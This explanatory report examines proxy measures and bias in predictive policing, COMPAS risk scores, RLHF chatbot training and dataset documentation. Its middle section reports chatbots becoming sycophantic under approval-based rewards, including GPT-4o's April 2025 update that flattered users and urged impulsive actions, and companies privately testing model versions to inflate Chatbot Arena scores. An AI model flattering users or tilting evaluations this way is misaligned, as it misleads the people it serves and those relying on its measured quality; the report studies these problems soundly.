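For each day of 2011, they recorded which parts of the city the program would have selected for extra patrols. The program would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The estimate for white people was slightly higher, at just over 15 percent, according to the American Mathematical Society.

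The estimate assumes that people commit drug crimes near their homes. Lum responds to this concern in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where the study originated. About 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than selling, she writes, and most drug use happens indoors. Selling may well cluster on particular streets, so some of the concentration in the records could be real. But selling would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

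### Predictions that decide where the next data come from

Police who follow a forecast will discover crimes mainly in the places it selected, and those crimes become training data for the next forecast. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the program sent patrols. The gap between the crime it predicted for those areas and for the rest of the city kept growing. This process adds more and more records of people the police already watch closely, whereas in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation of retraining, a badly served group gradually disappeared from the data.

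*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this mathematically with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. The mix of colours represents the crime records so far. Each day, a department with one officer draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

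Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B. District B has 52.4 percent of the crime (11 parts in 21), so under Ensign and colleagues' goal it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. The chance that the next ball added is B's is:

(0.11 × B's balls) / (0.11 × B's balls + 0.10 × A's balls)

With 100 balls of each colour, this gives 52.4 percent, which is correct. But once B has 52.4 percent of the balls, the chance rises to 54.8 percent, because the officer visits B more often and also finds slightly more crime on each visit. At 60 percent of the balls, the chance is 62.3 percent. The chance always exceeds B's share of the balls, so that share keeps growing towards 100 percent. The table shows this growth, ignoring random variation.

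| Patrols so far | A's balls | B's balls | B's share of balls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 3,300 | 259 | 285 | 52.4 |
| 134,000 | 5,767 | 8,650 | 60.0 |
| 2.9 million | 102,400 | 204,800 | 66.7 |

Even with 100 patrols a day, district B would take nearly four years to reach 60 percent and about 79 years to reach two-thirds. Ensign and colleagues' proof that B eventually gets every patrol is therefore a poor guide to what happens within a few years when two districts are nearly alike. If the crime rates were identical, the shares would settle at random, and the department would never learn that the rates were the same. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split would be equally likely.

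The loop can work much faster when crime rates differ more and the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. This kept the number of balls small, so each new discovery had more influence. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending essentially all patrols to the first area, which had 56.7 percent of the two areas' estimated incidents.

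### Public reports and a correction

Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the officer goes, which weakens the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district B a final share of 53.6 percent instead of 100 percent. The first of the two Oakland areas would get 59.9 percent instead of the correct 56.7 percent. Public reports therefore remove most, but not all, of the distortion in these examples. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

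The proposed correction is to discard discoveries in proportion to how often the police visit. After an officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is the other district's colour. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there and 10 percent of those in B. Two districts with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of balls, and districts with rates of 10 and 11 percent settle at the correct shares. However, with equal crime rates and a 90/10 split of patrols, the department discards 82 percent of its discoveries. It could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

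A vendor could apply this correction to a program's inputs without changing the program. When Ensign and colleagues did so with PredPol, its predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. The correction has to leave reported crimes unchanged, because they do not depend on patrols in the same way.

The urn model assumes that:

- there are two districts and one officer, who goes to each district with a probability equal to its share of the records
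- the department keeps only a count of crimes
- officers and residents in both districts detect and report crime at rates that match the true crime rates
- patrols do not deter crime

Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if crime reports do not reflect actual crime. The assumption about deterrence also matters, because patrols that prevent crime leave officers with less to discover. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a Pittsburgh trial in which serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots, while 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. So few arrests could hardly have created a feedback loop like the one in the urn model. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictive policing reduced crime.

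### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. The company thereby conceded that drug records are biased, but its objection also means that the Oakland simulation did not test the product as police used it. Lum replied that uneven police attention or uneven reporting can bias any police data, whether they record arrests or complaints from the public.

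The best direct evidence on arrests comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). The Markup (2021) attributes this research to PredPol's founders. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The maps were randomly assigned to show boxes chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

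The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days with analysts' maps and days with the algorithm's maps. Black people made up 41.0 percent of the Black, Latino and white people arrested across the three divisions on analyst days and 40.6 percent on algorithm days. Total arrests did not rise on algorithm days.

Arrests inside the target boxes nearly doubled, from 169 to 326 after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. Brantingham and colleagues argue that this reflects better predictions, because the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The Black share of arrests in the boxes rose from 48.5 to 55.8 percent. The increase was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the margin of error is roughly 9 points either way, so a moderate change could easily have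 gone undetected.

The trial also compared the algorithm only with human analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, the trial would have found no difference between them and an equally biased algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest. The trial could not isolate a slow feedback loop either, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so crimes that patrols discovered on one kind of day could influence the maps for both.

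These results are reassuring about short-term use of a program that relies on reports of property crime, but they do not refute the Oakland simulation. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be justified for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

The benefit is also uncertain. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes the 7.4 percent as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

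### Reports from victims

Using only victims' reports avoids much of the feedback from patrols, but victims report crime at different rates in different places. In a 2014 survey in Bogotá, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 districts. In Usaquén, 18 percent of residents had been victims within six months and 13 percent of those victims had reported it, or about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Antonio Nariño, the figures were 15 and 33 percent, or about 50 reports per 1,000. Police records would make Antonio Nariño look about twice as dangerous as Usaquén, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

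Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá to match these rates. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone and had it choose 50 one-kilometre squares each day as hot spots. In Usaquén, it chose 20 percent as many hot spots as it should have. In Kennedy, a district where 28 percent of victims reported crimes, it chose 26 percent too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, made similar errors.

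An obvious remedy is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the correct figure, but the model still often placed them in the wrong squares within a district. Correcting that would require reporting rates for hundreds of small areas, and few cities have reliable rates even for whole districts. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This can reveal unusual reporting patterns, but not how much crime is missing from the records.

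The bias leaves low-reporting districts in Bogotá with too few patrols, whereas in Oakland it sent too many to heavily policed ones. It is hard to predict which American neighbourhoods would get too few patrols. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. Yet one might expect less reporting in Black communities with a history of harsh policing, because residents who see the police as legitimate are more willing to report crimes, according to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025).

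### Re-arrest as a label

Courts want risk assessment tools to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers can usually observe only whether the police arrest that person again. Northpointe developed the general risk score in its COMPAS tool to predict any arrest within two years, according to its *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012). Yet its guide for practitioners described the score as predicting a new "offense", as Larson, Mattu and colleagues point out in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

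Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates regardless of race. Both sides used re-arrest to measure reoffending, so neither calculation shows whether the scores predicted crime fairly.

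Some researchers prefer to predict arrests for violent crimes because police have less discretion over those arrests. The racial makeup of the people arrested also roughly matches that of violent offenders as victims describe them in surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether arrest is a valid proxy for violent offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

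| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, mostly because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. In Memphis, Tennessee, 89 percent of offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26 percent of the incidents led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57 percent were Black, and 54 percent of incidents led to an arrest. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

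Someone who commits one simple assault after release is about twice as likely to be labelled "re-arrested" in Nashville as in Memphis. A tool trained on data from both cities would underestimate the risk that people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black, will reoffend. Drug arrests are biased in the opposite direction. The general COMPAS score counts arrests of every kind, so we cannot tell from these figures which way its label is biased overall. The number of past arrests, a common input to such tools, has the same flaws.

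A low arrest rate is not necessarily good for Black communities. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes.

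### Predictive policing in 2026

Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

American police departments also increasingly use AI to draft reports and analyse evidence, according to Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026). In September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data, according to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. The units pass intelligence to local police, who then stop drivers without suspecting them of any specific crime. If the units learn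 from what those stops uncover, they will have the same problem as the patrols in the urn model, because nobody searches the drivers the units do not select.

With a record of where its data came from, a police department could have seen whether victims had reported each crime or officers had discovered it, and where officers had been patrolling. The department could then have excluded drug crimes or applied Ensign and colleagues' correction, which requires this information. Such details are often hard to get. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* does not separate reporting from recording because local police data almost never allow it. For COMPAS, a plain statement that the label was re-arrest could have helped courts avoid reading the score as the probability of a new crime. But counting the crimes missing from police records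 takes surveys of victims or of the public, however well the records are described. A description of the records also could not have shown whether Memphis made fewer arrests because its police did less or because its residents trusted them less.

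## User approval used as a measure of good chatbot answers

Chatbot developers often collect labels by asking people which answers they like. Approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, but people may like an answer that is wrong or bad for them, and the people who give ratings may differ from the chatbot's other users.

### From a click to a trained chatbot

In a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

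chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, a rater has an even chance of preferring either one, and a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give developers a similar signal from ordinary users, who rate one answer at a time.

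Training can greatly enlarge a small preference. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully reaches its goal gives:

odds of flattery afterwards = odds of flattery before × (60/40)^(1/β)

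With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise about 58-fold, so a chatbot that flattered users in 20 percent of its answers would come to flatter them in about 94 percent. Real training may stop well short of this. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring ones.

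### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

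OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

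A modest change in weighting can lead training to favour flattering answers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.6, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and training starts to favour it.

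OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore had the same weakness as the new reward signal, much as actuaries' tests of health algorithms had the same flaw as the cost label.

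Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give expert testers more say. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so it could miss harms that users don't notice. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or describes retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much those ratings contributed. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment.

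### Whether people reward flattery

Good experimental evidence shows that people can prefer answers that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either tended to endorse their actions or did not. People who talked to the endorsing version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Nobody could check who was right in these private conflicts, but in a separate experiment, 804 people judged scenarios in which most readers had blamed the user, and they also rated the endorsing answers about 9 percent higher. The version published in Science (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments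 with 2,405 people in total.

Simple praise seems to win less approval. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery, length or jargon. For each feature, three paid raters judged each of 100 pairs. They chose the flattering version only about half the time. The flattering answers typically congratulated users on their opinions or questions. The chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments instead endorsed what people had done, which may be more persuasive.

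Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested reward models trained on existing collections of preferences. These models favoured jargon and vague answers much more than the raters did. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. Training may therefore have turned a small imbalance in the data into a strong bias in the models. The researchers retrained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. Averaged over the five features, disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. For flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the models already favoured flattering answers less often than the raters did.

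The newest study, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates flattery from justified agreement. It used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer took the user's side. The table shows, in percent, how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. The last column covers mistaken claims about morality or relationships, and gives the percentage of preferred answers that were more agreeable minus the percentage that were less agreeable.

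| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to imagine being the user | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally prefer flattery, because the preference for agreeable answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair reading of what raters want. But leaving out ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent in the example above. A reward model trained on these choices does little harm if it learns to favour agreement only when the user is right, but the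 researchers warn that it may learn to favour agreement in general.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Who does the rating

A small group can have a lot of influence. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in one language, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues' own dataset contains a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses. They collected it between April and August 2023 from their website, which included Chatbot Arena, a service where visitors question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer.

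In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited 600 of these conversations and found that 76.3 percent were in English. They compare this with English speakers' share of internet users, which they give as 25.9 percent and attribute to the ITU. That figure probably came from Internet World Stats, whose *Internet World Users by Language* (2020) gives the same percentage and also matches the audit's figures for Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. The audit's references include Internet World Stats but nothing from the ITU, which Internet World Stats names as one of its sources.

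The baseline is therefore more than six years old, and it counts each person under only one language. A Nigerian who speaks Hausa at home and writes to chatbots in English might appear only under Hausa. Estimates also vary, and OBDILCI's *Results* (2022) puts English at 14.8 percent of internet users. English is over-represented in the conversations by either measure, but the audit's gap of 50 percentage points is approximate.

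The sample of 600 conversations is large enough for the audit's main finding. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that 777,453 conversations in the full dataset, or 77.7 percent, are tagged as English. But the sample is too small for studying rarer languages, as it has only one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

The age of the data matters more, because the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in other languages grew from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025 (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). The million conversations also include chats with a single model and contain no votes, so the audit describes the website's users rather than its voters. Those users differed from the public in more than language. Zheng and colleagues say that most were hobbyists and researchers interested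 in language models, and many of their questions were about software.

### Preferences across countries and people

An unrepresentative group of raters matters more when people prefer different answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created the PRISM dataset to study how preferences differ. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them rate answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare preferences between groups and among individuals within each group.

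The ranking of the models changed with the raters and the topics they discussed. Choosing a model by one group's ratings could therefore leave other people with a model they liked less. But a country's average is a poor guide to what a particular person there wants, so adding raters from more countries would not by itself produce a chatbot that suits everyone.

PRISM encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where people are likely to disagree, so preferences may vary less for requests such as fixing a computer program. The conversations were also mostly in English. The dataset averages only 20 participants per country, and many participants were in Britain and the United States, so it cannot give reliable results for most of the 75 countries.

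### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Votes on Chatbot Arena also determine a public ranking that companies use to promote their models. The site converts the votes into scores with a formula like the one for reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64 percent of the comparisons between them. Singh and colleagues examined records covering 243 models and argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

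Researchers found that companies could test several versions of a model privately on Arena's leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can choose its best result benefits from such errors. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

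Arena estimates a smaller advantage, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive after release. It rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that produced much larger gains, arguing that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Arena says that any company may test several versions and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It promised to state this rule more clearly and to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

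Private tests also give companies more of the public's questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena objected that the researchers had put open models' share at only 8.8 percent, when the true figure was 40.9 percent. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. The researchers estimated 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models that anyone can download but whose licences are less open, for a total of 38.6 percent.

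Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a competitor rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test made from Arena questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged the first test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about human votes, but it suggests that training on one audience's questions can improve a model's results with that audience without making it more knowledgeable.

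The operators also defended the practice on principle. According to The Decoder, they said that if testing and data help companies suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable if the aim is to please the site's visitors, but weaker if buyers treat the ranking as a measure of accuracy, or of how well a model will serve people who never voted.

### What could replace ratings

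A program can check whether computer code runs or a calculation is correct, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For open-ended requests like this, few signals besides user ratings are available on the same scale. Ratings cover questions people actually ask, and users are usually the best judges of whether an answer's tone suits them. OpenAI also found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

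The alternatives to user ratings have problems too. Experts may notice what users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but they can read only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's answers. Language models can judge far more, but the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, while human raters chose it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that instructing a model to reward qualities such as supportiveness or empathy could make the chatbot it trained slightly more sycophantic. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using ratings, but also to test the finished model in ways that do not depend on approval.

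A record of the raters and their instructions would have shown that HH-RLHF came from 143 people working in one language, who chose answers while imagining themselves as the user. Developers could then have recruited more varied raters or asked them to check users' claims before choosing. Instructions can matter in small ways too. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their raters to pay attention to formatting, which may have affected how they judged lists. A full record of Chatbot Arena's voters would be hard to make because visitors do not have to register. A record would also not have been enough to prevent the GPT-4o failure. OpenAI knew that it had added thumbs ratings, but not how they would interact with its other changes, and finding that out required testing the finished model for sycophancy. Even a detailed description of the raters cannot show whether an answer they liked was true or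 helped the person who asked.

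## Datasheets and dataset cards: what they record and whether they help

Many of the problems in the earlier cases would have been easier to find with a fuller record of the dataset. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for such records. There is some evidence that the forms help people notice problems, but dataset creators often leave out the parts most relevant to bias.

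### The questions on a datasheet

Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that give each component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing the same for training data. Its form has more than 50 questions in seven sections that cover a dataset from planning to maintenance.

| Section | Sample question, paraphrased |
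|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who funded it? |
| Composition | If the dataset is a sample, does it represent the larger set? |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Does a licence restrict how people can use it? |
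| Maintenance | Will the makers correct errors, and how will users find out? |

The researchers revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no.

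Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset makers read all of the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the form because they want makers to think about the answers. They do not regard a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, or as a complete solution to bias. One of their two worked examples is LFW, a face benchmark made of celebrity photographs. They chose it largely because its makers had documented it so well, though the people in it were still mostly male and white.

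### Forms for language, health and software

Bender and Friedman designed their data statements for collections of text or speech. Dataset makers describe the speakers or writers, the variety of language used, and the annotators. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* that this helps users judge how far results from the dataset might generalise. A developer could see, for example, that a collection of "English" tweets came almost entirely from one country.

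Google's Data Cards are shorter than datasheets. Gebru and colleagues describe an early one, for the Open Images photographs, as a lightweight version of a datasheet. According to a description reproduced on *AI Image Tools*, the cards cover where the data came from, what they represent, how to use them and how they performed in fairness evaluations. The cards concentrate on facts a user could not work out by looking at the data.

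Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Its responsible-AI extension adds standard fields for labelling, fairness, safety and legal compliance, according to *SIEVE* (2025). With these fields, a developer could search thousands of datasets for those with a stated collection period, which is hard to do reliably when each maker describes their dataset in free prose. Software can check that a field is filled in, but not whether the entry is true.

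In 2024, an international group published the STANDING Together recommendations for health data. The group advises dataset makers to describe which patients their data includes and any known sources of bias. It also advises users to check how well their models work for groups at risk of harm, a responsibility that the other forms mostly leave implicit.

### A sample entry

Suppose a city wants a program that sends telephone calls to the right department, and plans to train it on recordings from its helpline. A shortened datasheet for this invented dataset might read:

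| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training a program to route helpline calls to one of nine departments |
| Sample | 6,000 random calls from those that operators answered on weekdays between 9 and 5 in March 2025 |
| Known omissions | Evening calls, callers who gave up waiting, and every call on the interpreter line |
| Groups | Callers' age, sex and first language are unknown |
| Label | The department to which the operator first transferred the call; about one call in eight later had to move again, and the labels do not reflect this |
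| Unsuitable uses | Calls in languages other than English; estimates of demand for city services |

A developer who read this entry would know to collect evening and interpreter calls before using the program for everyone. The developer could also see that an operator's first choice is a proxy for the right department, so a program that matched every label would still send about one caller in eight to the wrong department.

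But the entry does not show whether operators misdirected some callers, such as people with strong accents, more than others, because the city recorded nothing about the callers. The makers also assumed that every call belongs to a single department. They did not write this down, probably because they did not think of it as an assumption.

### Matching questions to sources of bias

The table shows which of Gebru and colleagues' questions are most useful for each source of bias.

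| Source of bias | Relevant questions | What an honest answer lets a user do | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How did the makers choose the sample? Does it represent the larger set? Which groups does it identify, and how large are they? | Compare the data with the target population, then collect more, reweight the data or limit the model's use | People who are missing stay missing, and groups that nobody recorded stay invisible |
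| Developer assumptions | What was the purpose? Who collected the data? What did cleaning remove? Which uses are unsuitable? | Notice that the intended use differs from the new one, or return to the raw data and clean them differently | Makers cannot report assumptions they do not notice |
| Proxy metrics | What is the label? Did someone observe it, report it or infer it? Did anyone verify it? | Compare the label with another measure, or choose a different label | The intended quantity remains unmeasured, and the size of the error may be unknown |

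Datasheets cover proxy metrics least. Their main question about labels is whether the dataset has any and what they are. In the health care case, a company could have truthfully answered "total medical costs in the following year" without mentioning that hospitals would treat this as a measure of need. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it. Answering an extra question about what quantity the label stands for, and for whom it might be less accurate, would take dataset makers little effort.

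Heger and colleagues cite researchers who want documentation to cover assumptions more fully. Miceli and colleagues argue that it should describe the unequal power between those who commission labels and those who assign them, and that the people writing it should question categories such as race and gender instead of only counting the people in each.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. She asked 23 people, mostly machine-learning workers and students, to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a face recognition project for a national chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the project and 171 photographs, presented as a random sample of the training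 data. Boyd had selected the photographs so that 89 percent appeared to show white people and 71 percent appeared to show men. She randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well.

Ten of the 11 participants given a datasheet read at least some of it, although three complained about its length. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 participants without one. Four people, all with the datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. One engineer had been dismissing many of the datasheet's questions as irrelevant to the task, but said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it.

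These results are encouraging but weak. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a difference this large in its favour about 15 percent of the time. Five people with the datasheet and four without it raised biased training data unprompted, which is a smaller difference. The datasheet also stated outright that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so the experiment tested whether engineers respond to an explicit warning, which many dataset makers don't write.

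The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been thinking about bias in policing more than usual. Nobody trained a model, so the experiment does not show whether datasheets lead to fairer models.

Asking directly about ethical issues also worked well. By the end of the interview that followed the task, everyone without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue, though five of them did so only after Boyd asked about legal or ethical problems. She suggests that companies could ask their engineers this question from time to time, at irregular intervals so that they don't answer "no" out of habit. This would take much less work than writing a datasheet, but engineers would still need information about the data to decide what to do.

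### Time and incentives

Boyd wrote the datasheet in her experiment herself. To see how practitioners would fill one out, Heger and colleagues asked 14 people on four teams at a large technology company to answer Gebru and colleagues' questions about a dataset they had recently used. Most took between 30 minutes and three hours. Only one of the 11 completed datasheets the researchers analysed gave consistently detailed answers. Many participants answered only the first part of each question, sometimes with just "yes", and one explained that nobody rewarded them for filling out paperwork.

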